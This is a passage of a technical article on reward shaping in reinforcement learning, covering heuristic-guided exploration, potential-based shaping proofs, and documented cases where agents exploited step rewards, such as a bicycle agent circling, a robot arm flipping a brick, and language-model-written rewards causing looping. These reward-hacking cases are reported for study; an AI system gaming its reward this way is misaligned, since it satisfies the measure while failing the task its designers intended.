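A designer can give the agent a rough estimate of how valuable each state is instead of choosing checkpoints. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) analyses how much exploration such an estimate saves. The agent uses the estimate to decide where to explore, while the task reward still determines which policy is best.

Let V\*(s) be the highest return the agent can obtain from state s, and Ṽ(s) the designer's estimate of it. The agent also gets a number β, at least 1, such that for every state:

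V\*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

The right-hand side is then an upper bound on the state's value. A smaller β makes the bound tighter, which gives the agent more information.

Suppose an agent stands between two rooms. The left room is worth 0.8 and the right one 0.3, but the agent does not know this. The designer estimates the right room at 0.25. With β = 2, the right room's ceiling is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so the agent can ignore that room once it learns that the left one is worth more than 0.5. With β = 4, the ceiling is 1, which is above 0.8, so the agent has to explore both rooms.

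Gupta and colleagues add this idea to UCBVI, an existing method that records how often it has tried each action and adds a bonus to the estimates of rarely tried ones. They make two changes:

- The method cuts any estimate of a state's value that exceeds the ceiling down to the ceiling.
- It scales the exploration bonuses to the designer's estimates, so that the agent spends less effort on states that cannot be worth much.

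An agent can safely drop an action if the upper bound on its outcome is below the value of the best action. If the difference is Δ, the agent stops choosing the action after a number of tries that grows at most in proportion to β²/Δ². It then no longer visits states that it could reach only through such actions. The remaining states form the "effective state space". In a maze where the agent starts in the middle and the goal is to the left, a good estimate can remove the right half of the maze from this space.

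The main result is a bound on regret, the total return an agent loses over its training by not following the best policy from the start. With a fixed estimate, the bound's leading term grows with the square root of the product of the number of remaining states and the number of episodes. Halving the number of remaining states therefore roughly halves the number of episodes needed to guarantee a given average loss. A smaller term accounts for the return lost while the agent discovers which actions to drop.

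The saving depends on the ceiling being correct. If the designer estimates the left room at 0.1 and keeps β at 2, the room's ceiling is 0.2. The agent will then settle for the right room's 0.3 and miss its best strategy. More visits to the left room can't correct the mistake, because the method cuts the agent's estimate back to 0.2 every time. Raising β to 8 makes the left room's ceiling correct again, but it also raises the right room's ceiling to 2, so the agent can no longer rule anything out and loses the time the other estimates would have saved.

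In simulated mazes, the modified method had less regret than ordinary UCBVI. The reduction was largest in a double corridor, where half the states were irrelevant, and much smaller in a single corridor, where all exploration led the same way. β values of 1.2 and 1.5 gave similar results, but very large values slowed learning, especially in corridors. Capping estimates at the ceiling usually helped more than scaling the bonuses. The agent could choose β from a list of candidates during training, with results close to those for a known β unless the estimates were poor.

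Gupta and colleagues made their estimates by multiplying each state's true value by a random factor. Their experiments confirm that a good estimate helps, but they don't show that a designer can produce one before solving the task.

### Planning less far ahead

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use an estimate of state values to shorten the period over which the agent has to plan. Their method takes an estimate h(s), called a heuristic, and changes both the reward and the discount factor:

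r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1 − λ)γE[h(s′)]

γ̃ = λγ

E[h(s′)] is the average estimate for the next state, and λ is a number from 0 to 1. At λ = 1, the agent faces the original task. At λ = 0, it considers only the next reward and the estimated value of the state it will reach. At values in between, it plans over a shorter period and relies on the heuristic for what comes later. In the original task, the agent has to look roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, or about 100 steps when γ is 0.99. Setting λ to 0.95 reduces this to about 17.

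A shorter horizon makes the problem easier to learn but may change its best solution. If the heuristic h is wrong by at most ε, ignoring any constant added to every state, the return falls by at most ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, that is about 30ε. The method therefore raises λ towards 1 during training, so that the heuristic guides the early search and gradually loses its influence.

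Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of ten states. The best policy is always to go right, although the agent loses 0.2 in reward before it gains any, while a small reward is nearby on the left. Without a heuristic, halving the discount factor (λ = 0.5) makes the agent short-sighted. Cheng and colleagues compared two heuristics, the state values of a random policy and those of the short-sighted policy. The random policy earned less reward from the starting state, but its values rose and fell along the chain in the same way as the true ones. With that heuristic, the agent found the best policy even at λ = 0.5. With the short-sighted policy's values it did not, though it would have as λ approached 1.

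Cheng and colleagues add the heuristic to the reward, so an overestimate can lead the agent to a poor state. They therefore recommend cautious heuristics, such as the returns that an existing policy actually achieves. Gupta and colleagues instead use the heuristic as a ceiling, so an estimate that is too low can make the agent overlook a good state.

Cheng and colleagues tested their method on a version of Reacher, the task with the two-jointed arm, that gave 0 at the goal and −1 at every other step. The heuristic was based on the fingertip's distance from the target. SAC, a standard method for continuous control, struggled to learn from this reward. Over 30 runs, it reached the best performance much sooner with the heuristic and the shorter horizon. A constant penalty guarantees polynomial search in Koenig and Simmons's setting, but it was not enough here. Their proof assumes a finite table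 of actions, and an arm with continuous movements has infinitely many.

Potential-based shaping with the same heuristic also performed poorly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that shaping kept the original long horizon and changed the scale of the rewards, which SAC is sensitive to.

They also tried four tasks that already had frequent rewards, using heuristics learned from earlier data. Learning was again faster, but the gain was small in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. In the swimming task, the agent may have settled on a worse local optimum. They tuned the schedule for λ separately for each task and heuristic, so a designer using the method for the first time might see a smaller speedup.

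### Winning as the only reward in Dota 2

In 2019, OpenAI compared the two kinds of reward in Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI's usual reward function was strongly regulative. Zhai and colleagues list some of the amounts: 5 for winning, 2.25 to 4.5 for destroying a tower, 6 for destroying a barracks, and small amounts for gaining gold and experience.

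In a small-scale experiment reported in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) trained an agent that was rewarded only for the result of the game. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 155 and consistently beat a hand-written program rated 100, which surprised the researchers. The agent needed far more games than the one with the shaped reward, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of the reward, because the researchers also lengthened the planning horizon from 180 seconds to an hour, which itself makes learning harder.

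OpenAI's agents trained against copies of themselves, and one side wins every completed game, so the first success came early. In Vastola and Rajan's terms, the reward was sparse in time but much less so in space. It was hard to work out which actions had led to a win, since games in OpenAI's main project averaged about 20,000 steps.

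## What goes wrong when robots are rewarded for steps?

The Pacman player rewarded for survival learned to neglect its food, and designers of robots and self-driving cars have had similar problems. An agent may collect the same bonus repeatedly, satisfy a faulty measure of a subgoal, or earn more by waiting than by finishing. Nearly all the documented cases come from simulations, where an agent can fall off a bicycle hundreds of times without hurting anyone.

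### A bonus the agent can collect again

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Balancing needed no step rewards. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a Danish article on teaching a computer to ride a bicycle, explains that the agent observed the bicycle's lean, the angle of the handlebars, and how fast each was changing. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling. On average, agents fell about 500 times before they could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

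For the ride to the goal, Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for driving towards it but no penalty for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned rewards on the half of each circle where it approached the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, shows the arithmetic with a row of four states that leads to a goal worth 100. Every move costs 1, and a move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3:

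- one move forward: −1 + 3 = 2
- one move back: −1
- round trip: 2 − 1 = 1

Riding from the far end of the row to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. An agent that shuttles between two states earns 1 per round trip, so without discounting its total eventually exceeds any fixed amount. With discounting, the loop is worth (2 − γ)/(1 − γ²) if the agent starts by moving forward. At γ = 0.99, the loop is worth about 51 and riding to the goal about 103. At γ = 0.999, the loop is worth about 501 and riding to the goal about 106. A bonus that is safe at one discount factor could therefore cause endless circling at another.

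The designer can prevent the loop by subtracting as much for moving away as the bonus adds for moving closer. A move back then gives a reward of −4 and a round trip totals −2, as it did before the designer added any bonus. This method is called potential-based shaping. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known shaping "bugs" to bonuses that lack this form. Giving each bonus only once per episode, like the waypoint rewards beside the table, also prevents the loop, although it can still change which route is best.

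Real robots can also learn to circle. *Problem and Setup*, a hobbyist's project log, describes a camera-guided robot that first learned to drive in tight circles. Its builder added a small penalty that kept growing unless the robot drove straight. This discourages circling, but it would also penalize a robot that had to follow a long bend.

### A measure that stands in for a subgoal

A designer who wants to reward a subgoal, such as grasping an object, needs something the program can measure. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm with three fingers to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. With a reward only for stacked bricks, the arm made no progress. The researchers therefore rewarded three stages, at every step for which the condition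 held:

| Intended stage | What the program measured | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | fingers within a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasping | first brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stacking | one brick on top of the other | 1 |

Early versions of these rewards failed in several unexpected ways. In one case, the program calculated the brick's height from the wrong point on the brick. The arm learned to flip the brick over, which raised that point and earned the grasping reward without a grasp. In another, the arm picked up the brick with a grip that made stacking impossible, because the reward measured only whether the brick was in the air, not how the fingers held it.

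In a third failure, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began. Suppose 100 steps remain and holding the brick throughout earns 25. If placing it takes ten steps without reward, success earns 90 and a fumble earns nothing, so an attempt earns more than holding, on average, only if it succeeds more than 28 per cent of the time. An arm that is still learning succeeds less often than that, so it loses reward by practising and gets stuck in a local optimum, even though a skilled arm would earn more by stacking.

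Moving the reference point fixes the first failure. For the whole task, Popov and colleagues added rewards that rose smoothly as the fingers approached the first brick and as the held brick approached its place on the second. With the stage rewards alone, the arm learned only to grasp. With the smooth rewards as well, it learned to stack in fewer than 10 million steps, which would take 16 robots less than ten hours. The smooth rewards further increased the reward for holding the brick near the stack, but presumably they also brought the brick close enough for a chance movement to complete the stack.

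Popov and colleagues also found a way to do without step rewards. They started attempts at random points along the path of a controller that could already stack the bricks, so some attempts began close to success. All ten agents then learned the task within a million steps, with a reward only for stacked bricks. The method still relied on the designer's knowledge, now through the starting positions, and someone first had to supply the controller. Without step rewards, it was not enough to start some attempts with the brick already in the hand.

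### Rewards and penalties for every step

A small reward for each step of survival, or a small penalty for each step of time or effort, can change which policies are best, even though it is the same at every step. Knox explains in the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policies unchanged if all possible trajectories from a given state last equally long. Most robot tasks don't meet this condition, because reaching the goal or falling over ends the episode.

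Suppose a walking robot needs 20 steps to reach a goal worth 10. It can also fall over on its first step, which ends the episode, or wander about until the time limit of 100 steps. Without discounting, the three strategies earn:

| Added to every step | Reach the goal | Fall at once | Wander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −10 | −1 | −100 |
| +1 | 30 | 1 | 100 |

The penalty makes falling the best strategy, as with Koenig and Liu's robot near the stairs, and the survival reward makes wandering the best strategy. A larger goal reward solves both problems, but it has to exceed 19 in one case and 80 in the other. The designer can instead penalise the fall, or let the episode continue afterwards so that the penalties don't stop.

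A penalty for accidents can teach an agent to stand still. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that earns 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. If it crashes on a fraction p of its trips, driving earns 10(1 − p) − 50p = 10 − 60p on average, which is positive only if p is below one in six. A beginner that crashes on half its trips averages −20, so it does better by staying parked, but then it never learns to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that can already drive reasonably well, or with a small crash penalty that rises to its proper value as the car improves.

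Rewards for being in a good state have a similar effect. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked people with training in reinforcement learning to write reward functions for a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, and then it has to go back to the water to drink. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

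A reward function here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. One participant ranked the four conditions from worst to best and chose these:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best strategy under this function is to stay at the water and drink for ever, which scores nothing on the actual task. An agent beside the water collects 0.3 a step at no risk. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only about a 39 per cent chance of reaching it before becoming thirsty, and it then loses 1 per step on the walk back. The ranking of the four conditions was sensible, but judging each one separately was a mistake because training adds up the rewards over the whole episode. If the hungry-but-not-thirsty reward is zero or negative, the agent no longer collects reward by waiting.

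### Reward functions tuned to one algorithm

Designers usually notice an agent that drinks for ever, change the reward values and train again. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92 per cent of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Trial and error catches obvious faults, but it can produce a reward function that works only with the learning algorithm and settings the designer used.

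Booth and colleagues tested how much an agent's discount factor and learning rate affect which reward functions work best. They gave each of the four conditions in Hungry Thirsty one of nine reward values and discarded functions that obviously favoured drinking for ever, which left 5,196. They then trained ten Q-learning agents on each function at several discount factors and learning rates, and ranked the functions by the actual task score that agents accumulated during training. Rankings at different settings were almost unrelated. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12.

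One reward function gave the agent 0.1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 further runs per setting, agents averaged between 87,000 and 102,000 at γ = 0.8, but only between 5,000 and 20,000 at γ = 0.99. A designer who tested only γ = 0.8 would have thought the function was good.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues took 107 functions that participants had tried, all of which specified the task correctly at least when the food and water were in neighbouring corners. They trained agents on them with Q-learning and three neural-network methods (DDQN, A2C and PPO). Most of the methods' rankings of the functions were again nearly unrelated to each other. With one function, agents averaged 232,055 under DDQN and 107 under A2C. Under A2C and PPO, the best function was the task score itself, with no step rewards.

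The study of human designers had 30 participants, mostly graduate students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, with a bonus for the ten best agents. They tried four different reward functions on average. The main results were:

- **Unnecessary shaping:** 97 per cent added step rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the task score alone.
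- **Wrong task:** 53 per cent submitted a function whose best strategy differed from the intended one in at least some layouts. Most of these functions worked when the food and water were close together and failed when they were far apart.
- **Overfitting:** 15 of the 22 participants whose functions could be compared, or 68 per cent, had rejected a function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms.

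The overfitting figure depends on a fairly generous definition. A participant who tried four functions counted as overfitting if any of the three rejected ones beat the final choice under any of three algorithms, none of which used the participant's own settings. The 53 per cent figure is more worrying because it doesn't depend on the learning algorithm. Participants' remarks also suggest a cause, as 83 per cent talked about how good each condition was and only 30 per cent talked about how rewards accumulate.

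Knox and colleagues recommend writing down the task reward first and keeping any step rewards separate. The designer can then tune the step rewards by trial and error without changing the definition of success, and can plot the total reward and the task reward separately during training. If the total rises while the task reward stays flat, the agent is collecting more step rewards without getting better at the task.

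### What driving rewards imply about crashes

Designers may be satisfied with a reward function that still rewards steps, as research on self-driving cars shows. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and found that 13 rewarded ways of driving as well as results. They examined ten of the papers closely, usually with help from their authors. Some cars earned more for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, or steering straight, and one lost reward for changing lanes. These habits are usually good, but a car that loses reward for changing lanes has less incentive to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

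In one of these papers, a car in a racing game learned to stay near the middle of the track because its reward function rewarded that position. The paper acknowledged that this kept the car from taking the best line. Knox and colleagues closely examined eight shaped reward functions. None of them separated the step rewards from the task reward or came with an argument that the shaping was safe.

They then compared a drive in which the car does well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate returns gave the crash a higher return. Knox's lecture illustrates this with a car that gets 1 point for each stretch of progress and loses 1 for a crash. After four stretches and a crash it has 3 points, while the parked car has none. One of the seven functions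 gave up to 1 point per step for speed and subtracted 10 for a collision, so ten steps at 80 km/h offset a collision.

The other two functions ranked these drives correctly, so Knox and colleagues measured how much risk each one allowed by calculating the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have equal returns. One of the two, written for crossing intersections, gave 1 for getting across and −10 for a collision, with a small penalty per step. Ignoring that penalty, driving has a higher return than staying parked if the car makes more than ten safe crossings for every crash. If a crossing is 50 metres long and the failed attempt counts as half a crossing, the break-even point is one collision every 525 metres.

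For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel between collisions reported to the police. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would score higher by driving than by staying parked.

These figures describe the reward functions, and the trained cars may have behaved much better. Every function could still reward a safe arrival more than a crash, so a car that learned to drive perfectly would have no reason to hit anything. The problem arises when a safe arrival is uncertain and the function favors setting out anyway. One of the seven functions was for the racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Knox and colleagues also left out discounting, which most of the papers used in training.

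A much larger crash penalty would correct the preferences, but it could leave an untrained car parked forever. With Knox's penalty of 50, an untrained car already stays parked, while a car that crashes on one trip in ten earns an average reward of 4 and prefers driving. The penalty is therefore too high for early training but far too low for a car on public roads. This is why the proposed fix changes the penalty during training and sets its final value according to the risk people would accept.

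### Reward functions written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions as program code, and some of their mistakes resemble those of human designers. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a description of a task and trained agents on the reward function it wrote. In DoorKey, the task with a key and a locked door, one function gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward, wherever it led, so fifty steps added up to a full point. The agent learned to go in circles, as the bicycle had, and reached the goal in only about 5 per cent of episodes.

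Wang and colleagues call this *reward flooding*, in which frequent small rewards outweigh the reward for finishing. The other common fault was misunderstanding the program's interface. A function might use the wrong number for an action and so reward a different one, or try to read information that the simulation didn't supply. Less often, the bonuses seemed too small to have an effect.

As a repair, the researchers trained an agent for 500 episodes and sent the results back to the model with a list of typical faults. An automatic check added a warning if the total reward was high but the agent rarely succeeded. The model could revise its function up to three times before the final training. The table shows average success rates over ten runs in four of the nine grid worlds:

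| Task | Task reward only | Model's first function | After revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Step rewards helped a lot in the two tasks with keys and doors. In LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did better on average without them, and revising the reward function recovered only part of the loss. The result in DoorKey also depended heavily on which reward function the model happened to write. The standard deviation of the success rate was 47.5 percentage points between functions, compared with 0.3 points between training runs with the same function.

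Much of the improvement came from telling the model what to avoid. When the researchers sent back only the numerical results, the success rate in KeyCorridor was 11.5 per cent. With the list of typical faults but no specific warnings, it was 70.7 per cent. In a later test, they included the list and a full description of the interface from the start. The interface errors disappeared, and the first functions succeeded much more often in DoorKey: 79 per cent of the time for Haiku 4.5, 91 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 99.5 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Revising the functions then had no statistically clear benefit for any of the three models.

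The automatic check gave false warnings on running tasks such as HalfCheetah. These tasks have no point at which the agent succeeds, so the program always recorded a success rate of zero. The check therefore flagged high rewards as reward hacking every time, and the model responded by removing rewards that had been working. Replacing the check stopped the false warnings but did not make the revised reward functions clearly better than the first ones. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, training longer on the standard reward worked much better than revising the reward function.

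### How common are these failures?

Nobody has measured how often step rewards fail in robotics. Popov and colleagues describe their failures without saying how many reward functions they tried, and Wang and colleagues list recurring faults without counting them. Booth and colleagues give a percentage, but only for one small grid world and an hour's work. The review that found seven of nine driving reward functions preferred a crash covers real research projects, but it counts faulty preferences, which may or may not have led to bad driving.

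Collecting more anecdotes would not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many reward functions worked without incident. Selection also biases the anecdotes in both directions. People retell striking failures, such as the circling bicycle, which was still in Klassen's slides 18 years later, but designers repair most failures before they publish. Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers and suspect that trial and error had already removed them. All eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error.

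The rate of exploits under step rewards would also need to be compared with the rate under goal-only rewards, since agents find exploits under both. Published papers rarely contain enough detail for this comparison. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one fully described its reward function, its discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that ended an episode.

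## Can steps be rewarded without changing which strategy is best?

Step rewards can leave the best strategy unchanged if the agent eventually has to give back whatever it collects. Potential-based shaping works this way. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the task's own reward plus

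F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added reward F is the potential of the new state, discounted by one step, minus the potential of the old state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding F does not change the set of best policies, whatever potentials the designer chooses. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had obtained a version of this result in 1975.

### Two examples

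Klassen gives potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four states in the row that leads to the goal. Every move has a reward of −1 except the move into the goal, which has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. With shaping, a move forward between these states earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a move back earns −1 − 3 = −4, so a round trip loses 2. If the goal has a potential of 0, the last move earns 100 − 9 = 91. Going straight to the goal then earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 91 = 97, the same as without shaping.

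The designer of the charging robot could put the waypoint rewards in this form by setting the potential to 0.1 times the number of waypoints visited so far, and to 0 at the charger. With γ at 0.99, the robot gains 0.099 at the first waypoint and nearly as much at each of the other two. It loses 0.001 to 0.003 per move between waypoints and 0.3 on reaching the charger. The discounted total of these gains and losses is zero, so the route under the table is again the best one, with a return of 0.860 against 0.843.

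### Why the best policies stay the same

Let Q\*(s, a) be the highest return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which E is the average over the possible next states:

Q\*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]

Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Inside the brackets, add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

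The terms r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaped reward, so this is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q\* − Φ in place of Q\*. For γ below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the best returns in the shaped task are Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping subtracts the same number from the return of every action in a state, so the best action stays the best. It also subtracts Φ(s) from the returns of any fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

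If the potential of every state equalled the highest return available from it, the highest shaped return from every state would be zero. Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Shaping*, points out that value iteration would then finish after one sweep. But a designer would have to solve the task first to know these potentials.

### In what sense no other bonus is safe

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If an extra reward does not have the potential-based form, then for some environment and task reward, none of the policies that are best with the extra reward are best under the task reward alone.

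The reason is easiest to see without discounting. If an extra reward is not a difference of potentials, there must be two routes between the same two states that collect different totals of it. The route that collects less extra reward may earn more task reward, but by a margin smaller than the difference in extra reward. Adding the extra reward then gives the other route the higher total, even though it is worse at the task.

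A bonus that isn't potential-based can also leave the best strategy unchanged. In the example with a four-step and a six-step route, the short route stayed best with such a bonus of 0.5 because the bonus was below the threshold of 0.85. But the designer had to know both routes to be sure of this, which isn't necessary with a potential-based bonus.

Other forms of added reward can also leave the best strategy unchanged under additional conditions. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes one for tasks with episodes of limited length. The agent may receive any bonus for exploring, as long as later deductions fully cancel it by the end of the episode.

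### Shaping as a starting guess

Ng, Harada and Russell tested their method in a grid world with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Every move earned a reward of −1. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, so an attempt to get closer gained about 0.8 cells on average. They estimated the number of moves needed to reach the goal as the number of cells to it divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. In a ten-by-ten grid, for example, the start has a potential of −18/0.8 = −22.5. Agents learned faster with either this potential or half of it than without shaping.

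In another version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was now −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal, so collecting a flag raised the potential by t/5. Shaping again made learning faster.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains where the speed comes from. Take two Q-learning agents. One receives shaping rewards and starts with all its estimates at zero. The other receives no shaping rewards, but its estimates for each state s start at Φ(s). Suppose both go through the same sequence of moves. On each move, the shaped agent corrects its estimate in proportion to

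r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The other agent's rewards don't include Φ, but its estimates for s and s′ include Φ(s) and Φ(s′) from the start, so its correction is the same. The two agents' estimates therefore always differ by exactly Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. If the agents choose actions by comparing estimates, as most do, they behave identically throughout training.

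For an agent that keeps its estimates in a table, potential-based shaping is thus equivalent to choosing the starting values. Wiewiora concludes that the designer might as well write the potentials into the table. Koenig and Simmons's results on starting values therefore apply to shaping too, and potentials that are too low can make the first search for the goal exponentially long. In the ten-by-ten grid, half the potential gives the start a value of −11.25, although the total reward for the trip is at most −18. This optimistic value encourages the agent to try moves it hasn't tried yet.

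The theorem does not guarantee that an agent will find the best strategy in limited time. High potentials along the six-step route would make the agent explore that route first, so it could miss the four-step route if training stopped early, just as it could with a small bonus.

### When an episode ends

The payback is complete only if the potential is zero where the episode ends. Over an episode of N steps, the shaping rewards add up to

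γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

All the potentials in between cancel. The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), but its actions determine the final state s_N. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows with a simple choice how this can change the best policy. From a state with a potential of 0, the agent can go to either of two final states:

| Final state | Task reward | Potential | Shaped reward at γ = 0.9 | With a final potential of 0 |
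|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 0 |
| Second | 100 | 10 | 109 | 100 |

With the original potentials, the agent prefers the worthless state for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential of both final states to zero restores the right choice.

Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode can cause a different problem during training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a nine-by-nine grid containing a line of lava with a single gap. Their potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start, so it is about −0.5 halfway to the goal. Stepping into lava there ends the episode and raises the potential to 0, so the agent immediately gains about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns only about 0.12.

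Dying is still never the best choice, because the shaping rewards of a whole episode have the same discounted total whether it ends in lava or at the goal. But the agent has to learn this. During the first 500,000 of three million training steps, 53.3 per cent of episodes with this potential ended in lava, compared with 22.5 per cent without shaping. These deaths only waste time in a simulation, but a physical robot that learned this way could do a lot of damage before its policy became safe.

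### Potentials that change or depend on actions

A designer may want to improve the potentials while the agent is learning. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this doesn't change which strategy is best, as long as the reward function deducts the potential a state had when the agent arrived, not the one it has when the agent leaves. If a state's potential is 5 when the agent arrives and the designer then raises it to 8, the deduction on leaving must still be 5. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving its potentials throughout training.

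Many neural-network methods store past moves and train on them repeatedly, which makes this rule easy to break. Bahrpeyma warns against updating the potential of a stored move's new state but not its old state, because the terms then no longer cancel. Updating both is valid at any one moment, but the reward function then keeps changing as the agent learns, and the theorem doesn't cover how that affects training.

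Potentials can also depend on actions, which lets the designer recommend a particular move. The agent then has to add the potentials back to the shaped values before it compares actions. Suppose action A is worth 10 and action B is worth 8, and the designer gives A a potential of 5 and B a potential of 0. The shaped values are 5 and 8, so an agent that takes the highest shaped value chooses B.

Dynamic potential-based advice combined both ideas. It learned action-dependent potentials from any advice a person gave, for example a reward of 1 for every move right or down in a grid with its goal at the bottom right. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that the agent has to add back the current potentials, which move away from zero as the method learns them. The method's inventors had argued that there was nothing to add back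 if the potentials started at zero. Without the correction, bad advice could leave the agent with a worse policy. Adding it preserved the best policy, but good advice no longer made learning faster.

Behboudian and colleagues instead used the advice to influence which actions the agent chose, and gradually reduced that influence to zero. Their agents learned faster with good advice and still found the best policy with misleading advice.

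### The common progress reward

Designers often reward an agent for progress, measured as its old distance from the goal minus its new one. This looks like potential-based shaping with minus the distance as the potential, but it leaves out γ. The exact form is the old distance minus γ times the new one. For an agent 100 steps from the goal, with γ at 0.99, the two give quite different rewards:

| Move | Progress reward | Exact form |
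|---|---|---|
| One step closer | 1 | 1.99 |
| Standing still | 0 | 1.00 |
| One step away | −1 | 0.01 |

The exact form rewards standing still and even moving away. It still doesn't change which strategy is best, because the discounted total of these rewards is the same whatever the agent does. An agent that stands still forever collects 1 per step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An agent that walks straight to the goal also collects 100.

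The progress reward gives more sensible rewards for single moves but can change which route is best. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the goal is two cells away, directly behind a thin wall. The agent can walk up to the wall and then go around it, or step aside first and then walk past it. Both routes take four moves. The discounted progress rewards total 1.64 on the first route and 1.44 on the second, while the exact form gives 2 on both. If the second route earned more task reward, but by less than 0.2, the progress reward would reverse the ranking.

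Leaving out γ has the same effect as using the exact form and adding (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step. With a distance potential, the added term penalizes being far from the goal. The penalty is usually slight at γ = 0.99 and disappears at γ = 1, where the two forms are identical. Parr notes that people sometimes leave out the discount in practice.

### The same best policy, but different learning

When a neural network replaces the table, the equivalence with starting values no longer holds in general. Bahrpeyma cites 2025 experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to every potential improved learning with neural networks, although in theory such a constant makes no difference.

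Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured the effects of shaping in 160 training runs with PPO. They used the grid with lava and a similar one with a wall instead. The agent had no memory and saw only a square of seven by seven or five by five cells. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal and the other the length of the shortest path around obstacles. Both had the exact potential-based form. The table shows the success rate averaged over the whole of training, with ten runs per entry:

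| Grid and view | No shaping | Straight-line distance | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

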